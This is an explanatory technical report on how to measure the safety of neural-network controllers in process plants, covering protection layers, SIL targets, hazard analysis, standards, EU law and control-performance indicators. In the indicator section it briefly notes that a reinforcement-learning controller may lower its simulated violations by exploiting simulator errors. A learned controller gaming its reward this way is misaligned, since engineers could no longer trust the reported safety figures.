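# Safety indicators for learned controllers in industrial plants

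## Learned controllers, protection systems and the meaning of safety in a plant

A learned controller is a control rule, usually a neural network, whose parameters engineers have fitted to data or to a simulation. It maps measurements from the plant, meaning the industrial process or machine under control, to settings for valves, fans, heaters or motors. An engineer can usually work out why a conventional controller opened a valve, because someone wrote its rule as a formula or a list of conditions. A network may hold thousands of fitted numbers that mean little individually, so the case for its safety has to rest on measurements, tests and proofs.

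An indicator is a defined quantity, with a unit and a way of measuring it, that people use to judge safety. Examples are the minutes per year that a reactor spends above its maximum temperature, or the probability that an emergency valve stays open when it should shut. Some indicators can be computed in an afternoon, while others require a decade of plant records. The usefulness of the quicker indicators depends largely on whether they track the ones that bear on harm.

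### The feedback loop

Control runs in a loop. A sensor measures the plant, the controller computes an action from the measurement and a target, an actuator such as a valve or a fan carries the action out, and the plant responds, which changes the next measurement. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, write one turn of the loop as three equations:

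xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, t)

yₜ = h(xₜ, t)

uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ, t)

Here x is the state of the plant, y the measurement, r the target and u the control action. The function f describes how the plant's state changes from one moment to the next, h describes the sensors, and κ is the control rule. For a tank of cooling water, x would include the temperature at every point in the tank, y would be the thermometer reading, r the 30 °C target and u the fan speed. In a learned controller, a neural network replaces κ. A network can also replace f, as a learned model of the plant.

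The controller receives the measurements y, not the plant's true state x, so a drifting thermometer makes even a perfect control rule act on wrong values. Small errors by the network can also build up through the feedback loop and carry the plant into states that the training data never covered, where the network may be badly wrong. Checking only the network's outputs against its inputs therefore misses part of the danger.

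### Two ways to train a controller

A learned controller can be trained to imitate one that already works, such as model predictive control (MPC). At each step, MPC uses a model of the plant to search for the sequence of actions predicted to best meet the control objective while keeping the plant within its limits. It applies the first action, then repeats the search with the next measurement. This search can take too long for a fast process. Engineers can avoid it by dividing the possible states into regions and working out a simple control law for each in advance, but the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this becomes intractable when there are many states or constraints. They therefore run the MPC offline on a large set of states and use supervised learning to train a network to reproduce its actions. The trained network can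 then compute each action in one quick pass, without a search.

Copying an MPC into a network does not fully preserve the limits, because the MPC has them written into its optimisation while the network sees only examples of actions that respected them. Verification therefore focuses on the worst-case approximation error, the largest gap between the network's action and the MPC's over all relevant states, which can be large even when the average gap is small. The survey points out that plain imitation also ignores the MPC's cost function. A valve setting that is two per cent off counts the same in training whether the plant is in the middle of its range or one degree from a limit. Some methods address this by training on the MPC's own estimate of each action's future cost.

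Reinforcement learning, the other route, needs no expert to copy. It trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The controller acts, usually in a simulator because early attempts are poor. A formula scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-scored behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, a safety limit enters the score as a penalty, which gains elsewhere can outweigh. Suppose that running the plant hot earns one extra unit of reward per step, and that each limit violation subtracts 100. A controller that runs hot and breaks the limit once in a thousand steps gains 1 per step and loses an average of 0.1, so training will favour it.

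Neither route produces a full written statement of what the network should do. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains why this matters for safety engineering. Classical assessment starts from requirements on the whole system, refines them down to each component, and uses fault trees to trace how component failures combine. A network's expected behaviour is generally given as a set of examples, which define it only for the inputs they cover. Even with a complete specification, learning does not guarantee that the network will meet it.

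### What the plant must do and what it must never do

Engineers can still specify the behaviour of the plant. Fink and colleagues separate functional requirements (for example, the temperature should settle around 30 °C) from safety requirements (it must never go above 60 °C). Control engineers work out the functional requirements with process engineers, in terms of convergence and stability, while functional safety engineers derive the safety requirements from a risk analysis. Mathematically, a safety requirement means that the state xₜ must lie inside a safe set for all times t.

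A controller can have a low average error and still be unsafe. One controller might hold the water half a degree from its 30 °C target all year, except for ten minutes at 65 °C. Sampled once a minute, its average error would be 0.501 °C. A second controller might stay three degrees off target all year and never pass 33 °C. The first controller's average error would be about six times smaller, but it would be the only one to have broken the safety limit.

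A safety limit is a value that a plant variable must not pass. Passing it is a limit violation, and a full description of violations includes how often they happen, how long they last and how far the variable goes past the limit. A harmful failure is one that violates a safety limit or causes damage, while a task failure only leaves the job undone, such as when a batch never reaches temperature. A success rate that doesn't separate the two can improve while harmful failures become more common.

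### Layers of protection

Hazardous plants rely on more than the controller for safety. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes several kinds of safeguard, which engineers arrange in layers.

The first layer of protection, basic process control, keeps the plant within its normal operating limits during start-up, steady running and shutdown. If a variable leaves that range, an alarm alerts an operator. The next layer is the protection system, which the process industry calls a safety instrumented system. It is separate from the controller and brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is reached. Its trips act when a measurement passes a set point, for instance by cutting off the feed to a reactor, and its interlocks block actions that could start a hazard. The last layer within the process is a relief valve or rupture disc, which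 opens under pressure without a computer. Outside the process, a wall around a tank, called a bund, can hold what escapes.

In the cooling example, the controller might aim for 30 °C, an alarm might sound at 45 °C and a trip might act at 55 °C. This leaves a margin for the water to keep warming after the trip acts, before it reaches 60 °C. The layers help only if they fail independently. If the controller and the trip share a thermometer and its reading sticks at 30 °C, neither will respond when the water overheats. HSE therefore wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, including in their power supplies and maintenance procedures.

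Operators are a less reliable layer of protection than they may appear. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It accepts a figure of one in a hundred at best, where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a plant claims that an alarm and its operator reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes the two together as a safety instrumented system.

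A learned controller usually belongs in the first layer. This is an inference from its function and from the rules for the other layers, since no standard explicitly assigns it there. Learned controllers are good at continuously adjusting a process for efficiency, which is the job of basic control. A trip has a much simpler task, and HSE favours simple technical solutions over complex ones for risk reduction. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the international standard for protection systems in the process industry, does not cover neural networks for that use.

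The controller still affects safety even though it sits in the first layer. Each time it lets the plant drift to a trip point, it creates a demand, meaning that the protection system has to act. More demands give that system more chances to fail, so HSE expects designers to account for the failure rates and failure modes of ordinary control systems.

The requirements change if the controller itself performs a safety function. HSE treats a continuously operating control system as safety-related if showing that the risk is tolerable depends on a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. Everything the system depends on to perform that function, including its power supply, must then meet the same demands for proven reliability. A plant operator could cross this threshold without declaring it, by removing a trip or raising its set point because the new controller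 has performed well.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be. Each level has two targets, and which one applies depends on how often the function has to act. For a function that has to act at most once a year, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed.

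| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A trip with a 0.005 probability of failure on demand falls in SIL 2 and fails about once in 200 demands. For a function that acts more than once a year or continuously, the target is instead a rate of dangerous failures.

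| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Only dangerous failures count towards a safety integrity level (SIL). A trip that shuts the plant down needlessly is a safe failure, although it costs money. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including its sensor, logic and actuator, so a neural network alone cannot properly be called "SIL 2". Besides the numerical failure target, the standard sets requirements for redundancy and the quality of the design process, because some faults are introduced during design.

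That last kind of fault matters most for a network. A relay wears out and fails more or less at random, whereas a trained network with fixed parameters does not wear out and repeats the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. Its hourly failure rate is the rate at which the plant produces inputs that the network handles badly. If the plant changes its feedstock, that rate can change even though the network stays the same.

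### Leading and lagging indicators

Plants already measured safety before learned controllers arrived, using lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count past harm or loss, such as injuries, fires and releases. Leading indicators show safeguards weakening before harm occurs, such as the share of scheduled trip tests that the maintenance crew has missed. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) recommends one of each for every critical safeguard, because many organisations relied on failure data and so learned of a weakness only when something went wrong.

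The line between leading and lagging indicators is not sharp. HSE counts any event in which a safeguard failed as lagging, even a near miss that hurt nobody. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), uses four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious events, such as a fire with direct costs of at least $100,000, and Tier 2 covers less serious ones. Tier 3 covers near misses, including demands on safety systems and excursions beyond safe operating limits. Tier 4 covers checks on operating discipline and management. According to the guide, no defined line determines whether Tiers 3 and 4 are leading or lagging. In this report, a trip that prevented harm counts as a leading indicator.

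The tiers match those in RP 754, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade body. They are still in use. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) keeps them, and API (2026) published a fourth edition of RP 754 in August.

### Four tests of an indicator

The same four tests apply to any indicator for a learned controller, whether it comes from a simulator or from an accident record.

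An indicator should track harm. Average temperature error did not do this in the cooling example, and even official counts can miss some kinds of harm. The 2018 CCPS guide classes a leak of ten barrels of gasoline onto concrete within an hour as a Tier 1 event. If the same amount seeps into soil over two weeks, it belongs in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, because the threshold applies to sudden releases. The count therefore tracks fire danger better than damage to the ground.

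The quantity must also be measurable precisely enough to support the claim based on it. A controller with 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour fails ten times too often even for SIL 1, the least strict level. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, it still has a 93 per cent chance of completing a 30-day trial without one, so a trial with no failures is almost no evidence that a controller meets the target.

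The operating conditions also matter, meaning the range and relative frequency of situations that the controller meets in use. A result from steady running may not hold during start-up or after a pump failure. Fink and colleagues warn that even slight changes in a network's input, such as those that sensor noise or an inaccurate model can cause, may lead to unsafe outputs.

Last, an indicator should stay informative after engineers have used it to train or select the controller. CCPS asks for something similar, that indicators be "independent of pressure to achieve a specific outcome". Training applies such pressure automatically. If the reward penalises limit violations in a simulator, the number of simulated violations will tend to fall, partly because the controller has become safer and partly, perhaps, because it exploits an error in the simulator, such as a fan that responds instantly.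 Selection has a similar effect even without such an error. Suppose that 100 candidate controllers each break a limit in one per cent of simulated runs, and that an engineer tests each of them on 100 runs. About 37 will show no violations, but any of these the engineer picks will still break the limit in about one per cent of later runs.

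## How indicators are derived from hazards, standards and law

An indicator is most likely to track harm if engineers start with an accident they want to prevent and work towards a number they can read from the plant's records. Starting with data the control system already stores is quicker, but it tends to produce weaker indicators, such as average error.

### From hazard to indicator

Suppose the cooling water in the earlier example carries heat away from a chemical reactor. The hazard is a reaction that can produce heat faster than the water removes it. An accident scenario describes the sequence of events through which the hazard causes harm: the controller slows the fan on a hot afternoon, the water warms, the reactor overheats, and solvent vapour escapes and ignites. Water temperature is the plant variable that shows when this sequence is under way. The safety limit is 60 °C, the temperature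 at which the water can no longer keep the reaction under control.

The next step is to work out how much time there is to react. If the fan stops and the water warms by 0.5 °C a minute, it takes an hour to go from 30 °C to the limit of 60 °C. The trip is set at 55 °C, which leaves ten minutes before the limit. If the thermometer lags by one minute, the feed valve takes half a minute to close, and the water keeps warming for four minutes after that, the temperature peaks just below 58 °C. If the controller could make the water warm by 1 °C a minute, the same delays would take it to 60.5 °C, past the limit, even with every part of the trip working as designed. The rate of warming therefore needs its own indicator.

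| Step | Result in the cooling example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A reaction that can outpace its cooling |
| Accident scenario | Slow fan, warm water, overheated reactor, escaping vapour |
| Plant variable | Water temperature |
| Safety limit | 60 °C |
| Time to react | 60 minutes from fan failure, the last 10 after the trip point |
| Indicator and unit | Times the water reaches 55 °C, in demands per year |
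| Threshold | 0.1 demands per year |
| Sampling rate | One reading every 10 seconds |
| Denominator | Time with the learned controller in charge |

The time available to react determines the sampling rate. If the temperature is read only every ten minutes, the water could go from just under 55 °C to almost 60 °C unseen, whereas it can warm by less than 0.1 °C between readings taken every ten seconds.

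The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. If a plant records two demands in a calendar year but the learned controller ran for half of that year, the rate is four demands per year of operation. If both demands came during start-ups, even that rate is misleading, and demands per start-up would describe the risk better.

The time left before a limit is reached can also be an indicator. If the limit is 60 °C, water at 54 °C that warms by 0.1 °C a minute will reach it in an hour, while water at 50 °C that warms by 2 °C a minute will reach it in five minutes. The temperature margin alone would wrongly rank the first case as more urgent.

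### Finding the scenarios

Accident scenarios for process plants usually come from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant drawings section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with variables such as flow and temperature. For "more temperature" in the cooling line, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist. The deviations identify the plant variables to consider, and their consequences determine which variables need a safety limit.

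HAZOP teams tend to describe a control failure as a valve that sticks or a fan that stops. A learned controller can also fail with all its equipment working, by choosing a plausible but wrong setting. If it moves several valves at once, their combined settings may be dangerous in a way that a team examining one deviation at a time would miss.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, is better suited to such failures. It treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a component breaks. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls the process and with what feedback, and examine each control action. They ask whether harm could result from taking the action, omitting it, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or too late. Then they look for possible causes of each unsafe action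 or omission, such as a delayed temperature reading.

In the cooling example, slowing the fan while the water is above 45 °C and warming would be an unsafe control action. An engineer can count such actions in the controller's log. The count can rise well before any trip, because cool evening air may keep the water from overheating despite an unsafe action. STPA gives no frequencies, though, so the engineer can't use it to decide how many unsafe actions are too many.

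### The demand calculation

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) supplies the missing threshold. For a single scenario, analysts estimate how often the initiating event occurs and multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails:

H = D × P₁ × P₂ × …

H is the frequency of hazardous events, D the frequency of the initiating event, and each P the probability that one safeguard fails when needed. The analysts compare H with the frequency that the plant has decided to tolerate. In a related worked example in the guidance part of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016), analysts also start with a safety target. They then analyse the hazards, identify the events that do not meet the target, and consider other layers of protection before adding a safety instrumented function.

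Suppose a conventional controller causes 0.1 demands a year on a trip, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. Hazardous events then occur 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. If a learned controller replaces it and causes 0.5 demands a year, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or once in two hundred years. Hazardous events are five times as frequent, even though the trip is unchanged. To return to 0.001 a year, the plant would need a trip that fails on only one demand in five hundred.

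Demands caused by the controller are therefore a safety indicator even where a separate protection system exists. The threshold of 0.1 in the cooling example is the tolerable frequency of 0.001 divided by the trip's failure probability of 0.01. If broken pumps or operator errors also cause demands, the controller's threshold must be lower, because the 0.1 limit covers demands from all causes.

The multiplication assumes that the trip's failures are unrelated to the demands. Suppose one in twenty of the learned controller's 0.5 demands a year comes from a faulty thermometer that the trip also uses. Those demands alone would lead to 0.025 hazardous events a year, bringing the total to about 0.03, six times the result of the simple calculation. An indicator for demands should therefore record their causes as well as their number.

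The formula also fails when demands become frequent. Yokogawa's *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System*, from a maker of control equipment, places process plant protection systems in the low-demand class, where demands come once a year or less. If a plant tests a trip yearly, each dangerous fault stays hidden for six months on average, so an average failure probability of 0.01 implies about 0.02 dangerous faults a year. If demands came every week, multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability would give 0.52 hazardous events a year. The true figure could not be much above 0.02, twenty times the original 0.001, because the trip has to fail before a demand can do harm.

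Demands accumulate slowly. A controller that causes an average of 0.5 demands a year, at random, has a 61 per cent chance of causing none in its first year. A better controller, averaging 0.1 a year, has a 90 per cent chance. A first year without demands therefore does little to distinguish the two, so the comparison also has to use earlier signs, such as unsafe control actions.

### The limit on credit for basic control

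IEC 61511 limits how low a failure rate a plant owner can assume for any controller in the basic control system, including a well-tested learned one. Clause 8.2.2 sets a floor of 10⁻⁵ per hour on the rate of dangerous control failures that analysts may assume as initiating events, according to a podcast on the standard by the safety consultancy Kenexis. That is about 0.09 a year, close to the 0.1 in the calculation above. An owner who claims a lower rate has in effect declared the controller a SIL 1 safety system and must build and manage it as one. HSE uses the same figure as its threshold for safety-related control. Kenexis calls the clause probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

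A second limit applies when the control system counts as a safeguard, for instance because it can correct a disturbance that started elsewhere. The plant may then credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of at most ten, unless it meets the requirements of IEC 61511. If the control system caused the disturbance, its ability to correct the disturbance is doubtful.

Both rules limit what a plant can claim, but complying with them does not prove that a particular controller achieves even the permitted figure. Analysts commonly assume that a control loop fails 0.1 times a year, a figure that originated with conventional equipment. An analyst who uses 0.1 for a learned controller without checking it is assuming the value that the demand indicator is supposed to measure.

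### Writing the requirement down

A limit in a hazard study is still a sentence in ordinary language, and a simulator or a proof tool needs something more exact. Fink and colleagues describe three steps, which they draw from recent standards and reports on machine learning and safety:

1. A functional safety engineer works with experts to set high-level safety requirements from a risk analysis.
2. A control engineer turns them into a concrete specification, such as staying within given temperature bounds.
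3. An expert in formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for proving properties of systems, encodes the specification as equations or logical formulas that a tool can check.

If the tool cannot confirm that the system is safe, the specialists revise the specification or the property and repeat the steps, often several times.

Fink and colleagues report that control engineers, safety engineers and formal-methods experts often misunderstand one another when they work together. The two groups of engineers start from different concepts, and neither necessarily knows the logics that the formal-methods experts use. The tools add to the problem because each supports the kinds of requirement usual in the field it came from.

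"Keep the water at a safe temperature" shows what can go wrong, because a control engineer may read it as the functional requirement and a safety engineer as the safety requirement. Written out for a temperature Tₜ at time t, the two readings are:

Settling: there is a time s after which |Tₜ − 30| ≤ 1 for every t

Safety: Tₜ ≤ 60 for every t

A controller can satisfy the settling property and still violate the safety property. Even the safety formula is incomplete until someone states the starting temperatures, disturbances and time period it covers.

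Encoding can also reverse the meaning of a result. In an example from Fink and colleagues, engineers wanted to know whether the network for a CERN cooling tower could ever choose a fan speed within a given range. The verification framework handles claims about all inputs, so the specialists gave it the opposite claim, that the speed always falls outside the range. A counterexample to that claim shows that the range is reachable, which is the result the engineers wanted, so it should not be counted as a failure.

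The same review separates properties of the network alone from properties of the whole feedback loop. A proof that the network always chooses full fan speed above 45 °C is useful, but the water can still exceed 60 °C if the fan is too small. A safety limit on a plant variable usually requires proving a property of the loop, which is harder. Fink and colleagues want tools that safety and control engineers can use without a specialist's help.

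### What the standards ask plants to measure

The most detailed guidance on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. A learned controller with a separate trip falls under the second. The report describes methods and risks but sets no binding requirements.

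It also gives an example scheme that sorts AI by its effect on safety functions. The plant examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety-related system | A network that decides when to trip a reactor |
| B | Helps to develop a safety-related system | A tool that proposes trip set points |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that causes demands on a trip |
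| D | Sits outside the safety function and cannot affect it | An energy-price forecast on an isolated computer |

ISO/IEC's example for Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which matches the demand calculation. A plant could place its controller in Level D only if segregation and limits on its behaviour kept it from affecting the safety function at all. That is hard to argue for a controller that can drive the plant to its trip point.

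The ISO/IEC scheme combines the usage levels with three classes of technology. Class I can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or Class III. A Class III network has no recognised route to acceptance, even at Level C. The scheme also allows only offline learning at Levels A to C, so a controller that keeps adjusting itself while it runs a reactor would not be allowed at any of these levels.

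The report warns that better accuracy is not generally enough to ensure safety, and that a single summary figure can hide safety problems. It advises engineers to consider how much test data supports a figure, to examine errors that matter for safety separately, and to keep monitoring the system in operation. Where absolute proof is impossible, they should derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system. The report leaves that rate to each application, so a plant still needs something like the demand calculation to find its own threshold.

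ISO/IEC connects hazard analysis to test data through four checks:

- Every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has data.
- The test data cover the reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
- There are enough sufficiently varied data for each of those situations.
- The results stay stable when inputs vary in ways that should make no difference.

The first two can become coverage indicators, such as the percentage of HAZOP scenarios that appear in the test set. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so the report suggests pairwise coverage for applications with middle-level requirements. If the cooling plant has four conditions with three values each (weather, heat load, pump state and sensor condition), there are 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but only a third of the possible combinations of three values.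 A test set with 100 per cent pairwise coverage could therefore miss a danger that arises only when hot weather, a heavy load and a failed pump occur together.

A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. Also titled ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, it is to have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC added parts 1 and 2 to its work programme on 6 May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2 assigns the series to a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice for part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the document is meant for use alongside the applicable safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61511 rather than replace it.

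### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

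The article prescribes no particular quantity or threshold. A provider might declare an average temperature error of 0.5 °C, but the buyer could not tell from this whether the temperature had been at 65 °C for ten minutes. The robustness requirement is more relevant to plant safety, since the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to meet it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as utilities, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

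The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. This wording clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one with fixed parameters. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that these data are kept for a year. These records could supply indicators, although the regulation requires them so that authorities can check conformity. A learned controller that performs no safety function is not subject to the outside assessment, but the machine must still meet the general requirements for control systems.

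### Whether a network may carry a safety function

Standards and laws differ on whether a network may perform a safety function or must always be safeguarded by a conventional one. ISO/IEC notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. Yet its own scheme allows AI in safety functions if suitable additional methods exist, and TS 22440 is to cover that use. The Machinery Regulation also has a procedure for approving machine-learning safety components, which suggests that they are acceptable in principle.

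The argument for allowing a neural network in a safety function is that it may recognise dangers that a simple trip cannot. For example, no single set point can detect a person near a machine or an early pattern across fifty sensors. ISO/IEC gives the potential for new methods of risk reduction as the reason to consider AI in safety functions.

Engineers show that conventional safety software works by matching each hazard with one or more safeguards and testing each safeguard separately. Separate tests are not enough for a network because, as ISO/IEC explains, data added to deal with one risk can change how the network handles the others. An engineer who retrains a network after it misses a pressure surge therefore has to check again that it still responds to overheating. ISO/IEC also notes that engineers using reinforcement learning often have no reliable way to judge whether an output is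 correct. One remedy it proposes is to redesign the system so that the risk no longer depends on the network, which amounts to moving the network to Level C.

Keeping the network behind a conventional safeguard has its own difficulties. ISO/IEC describes supervisors that restrict the network's actions and conventional back-up controllers that take over when a monitor detects danger. If the restrictions are too tight, the network merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour and its benefit is lost. If they apply only to its immediate output, they may come too late for a plant that responds slowly. For example, if the water warms by 1 °C a minute and continues to do so for eight minutes after the fan reaches full speed, a back-up controller must take over by 47 °C to avoid a trip at 55 °C. The number of takeovers and the temperature at which each begins would be useful indicators.

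On present evidence, a conventional safeguard is a better choice for most process plants than one that contains a neural network. The plant can test a temperature or pressure trip directly. The learned controller then has to stay within a demand budget, such as 0.1 demands on the trip a year, in conditions that largely resemble its training data. A network inside the trip would need a proven probability of failure in emergencies, and a well-run plant has the least data on emergencies.

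## Tracking error, overshoot and other control-performance indicators

Control-performance indicators measure how closely and smoothly the plant follows its target. They are available within hours, because the control system already stores the target, the measurement and the actuator position. By contrast, if a learned controller causes 0.1 demands on the trip a year, the most it is allowed, the first will take about ten years on average. The indicators' formulas don't include safety limits, so their relevance to safety depends on how close the plant is running to those limits.

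### The standard indicators

Most of these indicators start from the tracking error, e(t) = r(t) − y(t), the difference between the target and the measurement. Two integrals add it up over a period of length T:

Integrated absolute error (IAE) = ∫₀ᵀ |e(t)| dt

Integrated squared error (ISE) = ∫₀ᵀ e(t)² dt

The integral of squared error (ISE) gives large errors more weight than the integral of absolute error (IAE) does. If the water temperature is 0.5 K off target for 100 minutes, the IAE is 50 K·min, the same as if it is 5 K off for 10 minutes. The ISE is 25 K²·min in the first case and 250 K²·min in the second.

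Three more indicators describe the response when an operator raises the target from y₀ to r:

Overshoot = 100% × (highest value of y − r) / (r − y₀)

Settling time = the time after which |e(t)| stays within a chosen band

Steady-state error = the error that remains once the response has settled

The settling band is often 2 or 5 per cent of the step. In a practitioners' list, *How Do You Measure Control System Performance?*, McMillan counts a loop as settled once it has stayed in the band for more than four dead times. Dead time is the delay before a control action has any visible effect.

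Actuator travel adds up the movements of a valve or fan:

Travel = Σ |uₜ₊₁ − uₜ|

A valve that moves by two percentage points every ten seconds travels the equivalent of 173 full strokes a day, though the tracking error may be very small. A learned controller is not penalized for this movement if its reward depends only on temperature. The resulting wear matters most for safety if the trip relies on the same valve.

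### When overshoot becomes dangerous

Suppose a reactor must stay below 420 K, and its temperature overshoots by 60 per cent, or 12 K, whenever an operator raises the target by 20 K. A step from 380 K to 400 K peaks at 412 K, but a step from 390 K to 410 K peaks at 422 K and exceeds the limit. If the two responses have the same shape, their error integrals, overshoot and settling time are identical.

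The limit determines how much overshoot is acceptable:

Largest safe overshoot = 100% × (limit − target) / (target − starting value)

This gives 100 per cent for the first step and 50 per cent for the second. In a real reactor, the hotter step may also overshoot more, because many heat-producing reactions speed up as they warm.

Whether a steady-state error is dangerous also depends on the target. An error of 3 K is harmless at 400 K, but it can put the reactor over its temperature limit if the target is 418 K. Settling time matters when the plant has to leave a dangerous state quickly.

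### Stability margins

A loop can also become unstable, so that its corrections make an oscillation grow. This happens when corrections arrive so late that they push in the wrong direction and are strong enough to sustain the swing. Gain and phase margins measure how far a loop is from that point. Engineers calculate them from the loop's response L to a small oscillation of frequency ω:

Gain margin = 1 / |L(ω₁)|, where ω₁ is the frequency at which the loop lags by 180°

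Phase margin = 180° − the lag at ω₂, where ω₂ is the frequency at which |L(ω₂)| = 1

A gain margin of 3 means the controller could react three times as strongly before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate.

For a neural network, both margins can change from one operating point to the next. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and follows a different straight-line rule in each. A tiny controller for the cooling water might set the fan speed u, in per cent, from the temperature T with two such units:

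u = 2 × max(0, T − 30) + 8 × max(0, T − 40)

Each extra degree adds 2 percentage points of fan speed between 30 °C and 40 °C, and 10 points above 40 °C. If each point cools the water by 0.1 K per minute after a two-minute delay, the loop gain at frequency ω is |L| = K/ω, where K is 0.2 per minute below 40 °C and 1.0 per minute above it. The phase lag is 90° plus the lag from the delay, and it reaches 180° at 0.785 radians per minute.

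| Water temperature | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40 °C | 0.785 / 0.2 = 3.9 | 67° |
| Above 40 °C | 0.785 / 1.0 = 0.79 | −25° |

A loop with a gain margin below 1 is unstable. Under a heat load that needs 30 per cent fan speed, the water should settle at 41 °C, but its temperature would swing around that value instead. An engineer who checked the margins only at 35 °C would miss the instability.

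The lowest stability margin across all the operating points the plant visits is a better indicator than the margin at the design point. But margins only describe how a loop responds to small disturbances, and good margins in every region do not prove that the loop is stable when it crosses between regions.

### Bounds that stop a machine

Overshoot and steady-state error can also become bounds that a running controller has to respect. Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, applied this idea to a heavy wheeled machine at Tampere University in Finland. On each side of the machine, an electric motor drives a hydraulic pump that powers the wheels, and a neural network sets the motor speed. The permitted error in wheel speed narrows over time:

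ζ(t) = (ζ₀ − ζ∞) e⁻ᵃᵗ + ζ∞

Here ζ₀ limits the initial error and overshoot, ζ∞ limits the steady-state error, and a sets how quickly the bound narrows.

If the error reaches this bound, the program switches from the network to a robust adaptive controller, a mathematical control law that adjusts itself to counter disturbances. The program does not switch back during the session. The adaptive controller has a wider bound, o(t). If the error reaches that too, the program stops sending motor commands and shuts the machine down.

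One term in the adaptive control law is proportional to e/(o² − e²), where e is the error and o is its bound. This fraction grows without limit as e approaches o. With a bound of 0.04 m/s, it is about 30 times as large at an error of 0.039 m/s as at 0.02 m/s. But the motor has a maximum speed, so a large enough disturbance can still push the error past the bound.

The researchers trained the networks on a million pairs of motor and wheel speeds for each side. In operation, each network receives the target wheel speed but not the measured one, so it cannot correct a disturbance itself. They then ran three experiments:

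| Path | Controller | Disturbance | Bound on speed error, initial and final | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 6 m radius | Network | None added | 0.04 and 0.02 m/s | Stayed within the bound for 200 seconds |
| Same circle | Adaptive controller | Motor command raised by 8% | 0.10 and 0.04 m/s | Stayed within the bound |
| S-shape | Network, then adaptive controller | Motor command raised by 15% | Network's bound, then the wider one | Switched controllers and kept driving |

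The switch in the third experiment matches a simple calculation. The left wheels were moving at 0.14 to 0.17 m/s around that time, and 15 per cent of 0.16 m/s is 0.024 m/s, just over the network's final bound.

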